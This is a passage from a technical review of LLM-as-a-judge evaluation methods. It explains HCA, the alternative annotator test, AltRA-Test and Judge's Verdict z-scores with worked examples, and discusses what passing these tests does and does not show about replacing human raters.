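| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
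| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | – |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. The third item drops out because the raters disagree more than random marks would. On the commit messages, contested items make up half the "Why" data but get only 17% of the weight.

The score of 1 is not really a ceiling. On the second item, the judge is closer to the raters than they are to one another, because 4 is their median. An additional person would not score 1 either. Suppose three raters each mark 90% of answers correctly, and half the answers are right. Only answers on which the three raters agree unanimously then get any weight, and a fourth, equally good rater would disagree with them on about a tenth of those. That rater's HCA would be 0.80, or 0.86 with a panel of six. This is again because answers are selected by agreement. GPT-4's HCA of 0.87 on "Why" may therefore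 be close to what a seventh rater would get, which would fit its gap of only 0.03 from the held-out human.

HCA may also reward cautious marking, because a middling mark is never very far from anyone's. This could help explain why even small models with about 7 billion parameters scored 0.61 to 0.79 on readability, where the raters hardly agreed. He and colleagues warn that random and human marks are too close together on that dataset to support a ranking.

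### The alternative annotator test

A developer who wants to replace raters needs a decision as well as a score. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure for making one. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the judge labels them too. The researcher then does the following:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person left out. For numerical marks, use the typical distance from the remaining people's marks instead.
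2. Count the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count in both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a tolerance, ε. If it is significantly higher, the judge wins against that person.
4. Repeat this for every person, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people against whom the judge wins. The judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

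Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than one person on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 85% and the person's is 90%. With ε at 0.2, the judge wins, with a p-value of about 0.002. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is 0.16 and the judge does not win.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a tolerance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge in the example could therefore replace an expert but not a crowdworker whose record was the same as the expert's. They reason that experts cost more, so replacing them saves more. The tolerance is how much quality a researcher will give up to save money, and it strongly affects whether a judge passes. With a tolerance above 0.3, nearly every model they tested passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly every model failed.

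The correction is necessary because each extra test gives the judge another chance to win by luck. The tests also overlap, since each person serves as a reference for the others. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure accounts for this overlap and limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5%. With three people, a judge passes only if at least two p-values are below about 0.018, or all three are below about 0.027.

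The researchers applied the test to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. With plain prompts, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings. With other prompts, such as those with four worked examples, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

On SummEval, Mistral 7B matched or beat the left-out person more often than any other model did, although its marks had the lowest correlation with people's, at 0.12. This happened because people gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for factual consistency and Mistral did much the same, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. A program that always gave a 5 would probably have passed on consistency too. Calderon and colleagues suggest testing each quality separately and giving rare labels more weight.

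Other researchers have started to use the test. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses it to justify a judge, with labels from three graduate students on 146 questions. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested combinations of models and prompts that marked students' answers against 103 criteria. At least one combination passed on 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of all combinations passed. With about 56 combinations per criterion, some could pass by luck, and the correction within each test does not account for trying many combinations. The count of 90 is therefore probably too high unless the combinations that passed also pass on new answers.

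### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all the items. Many datasets do not meet this condition. In Infinity-Chat, for example, each person rated only a few of the answers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes the condition by comparing panels instead of individuals.

Their program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats, and three human labels for each item. It calculates the panel's Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one of the three labels with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this hundreds of times. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of the repetitions, the mixed panel's alpha has not dropped by more than a margin:

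margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

When people have an alpha of 0.60 with one another, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel needs an alpha of at least 0.56. The judge's own alpha with people can be even lower, about 0.54, because only two of the three pairs of labels on each item involve the judge.

The test allows a judge to raise agreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model must leave the group's agreement roughly unchanged. Omar and colleagues object that this standard would reject a judge for being more reliable than a typical person, but they offer a similar variant for researchers who want to preserve differences of opinion.

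In simulations with 100 items, judges that were more accurate than the raters passed the test 88% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. With 200 items, the more accurate judges passed 98% of the time. On real data, judges that passed with 300 items needed about 115 on average to pass. One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, so the test could be checked directly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test, though only for a task with definite right answers.

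The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, running each model only on the kinds of material it could handle. Judges passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 95 if each used its best prompt. The figure of 95 has the same problem as the 90 criteria, because the researchers chose the best prompts using the same items they tested the judges on.

The test works only if the human raters agree to some extent. The margin grows as they agree less, and in the simulations a judge that gave random labels began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their preference datasets fell below that threshold, including one of synthetic speech with a human alpha of 0.01.

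A judge can also pass against the whole pool of raters but fail against a group within it. On a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four judges passed against the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### Judge's Verdict and judges that agree too well

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, asked whether a judge's pattern of agreement would distinguish it from people. They had 54 models compare 1,994 answers with reference answers, and three trained annotators gave the same answers no credit, half credit or full credit. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, which 36 judges achieved. The researchers then calculated

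z = (judge's average kappa with people − average kappa between people) / spread of the kappas between people

Of the 36 judges, 23 counted as human-like, with *z* between −1 and 1, and four as super-consistent, with *z* above 1. The other nine had *z* below −1.

The distinction between the two classes is fragile. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the spread is calculated from three numbers. The four super-consistent judges had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, barely above the human average of 0.801. Bagel-34b counted as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, even though GPT-4.5 counted only as human-like with 0.806. The published scores also do not follow from the formula. One judge has a *z* of almost zero, although its kappa of 0.780 is 0.021 below the human average.

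Han and colleagues cannot say whether super-consistent judges are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people notice. When answers have a definite right verdict, an accurate judge should agree with people more than they agree with one another, as the flawless judge did in the first section's example. Merely human-level agreement would then be a sign of error in the judge. On a matter of taste, a judge could reach the same high agreement by always giving the most popular verdict, and the kappas would not distinguish the two cases.

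### What a pass means

Both replacement tests assess whether a judge could replace one rater, but developers often want to replace all of them. In the first section's example, the majority of three raters was right about 97% of the time and each rater only 90%, so replacing that panel with a judge as good as one rater would more than triple the error rate. Running the judge three times would not restore the lost accuracy if it repeats its mistakes. Passing either test is therefore stronger evidence for replacing a single rater than for replacing a panel.

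A pass also applies only to the kind of item tested. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, every judge passed when labelling opinions in restaurant reviews, but all of them failed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human raters had an alpha of 0.90 and no mixed panel exceeded 0.61. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately. A judge that can replace a human rater on trivia may not be able to replace one on essays, or on trivia questions whose lists of reference answers are incomplete.

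The choice of raters can decide the result regardless of the judge's ratings. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, a crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of the crowd panel. The average of three experts' ratings correlated at no more than 0.07 with the same panel, about the same as the judge's. An expert would therefore have looked like a very poor substitute for a crowdworker.

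The expert baseline in that study has a different flaw. On average, one expert's marks correlated at 0.76 with those of the other two, while the judge's correlated at 0.55 with those of all three. But the experts marked the summaries twice, and the second time they could see one another's earlier marks. Their agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Unlike the judge, a held-out expert had therefore seen some of the opinions that made up the target.

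Raters can also share a mistake, and a judge that avoids it then scores worse. Suppose 20 of 100 medical answers contain a false claim that only one rater in ten notices, and raters mark each of the other 80 correctly 90% of the time. Two raters then agree on 82% of the answers, including most of the 20 with a false claim, usually because both missed it. A flawless judge agrees with a rater on 90% of the ordinary answers but only 10% of the other 20, or 74% overall. It scores lower than another human would because it catches false claims that most raters miss. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test for categorical labels always gives the majority verdict, so that judge would usually miss the false claim in these 20 answers.
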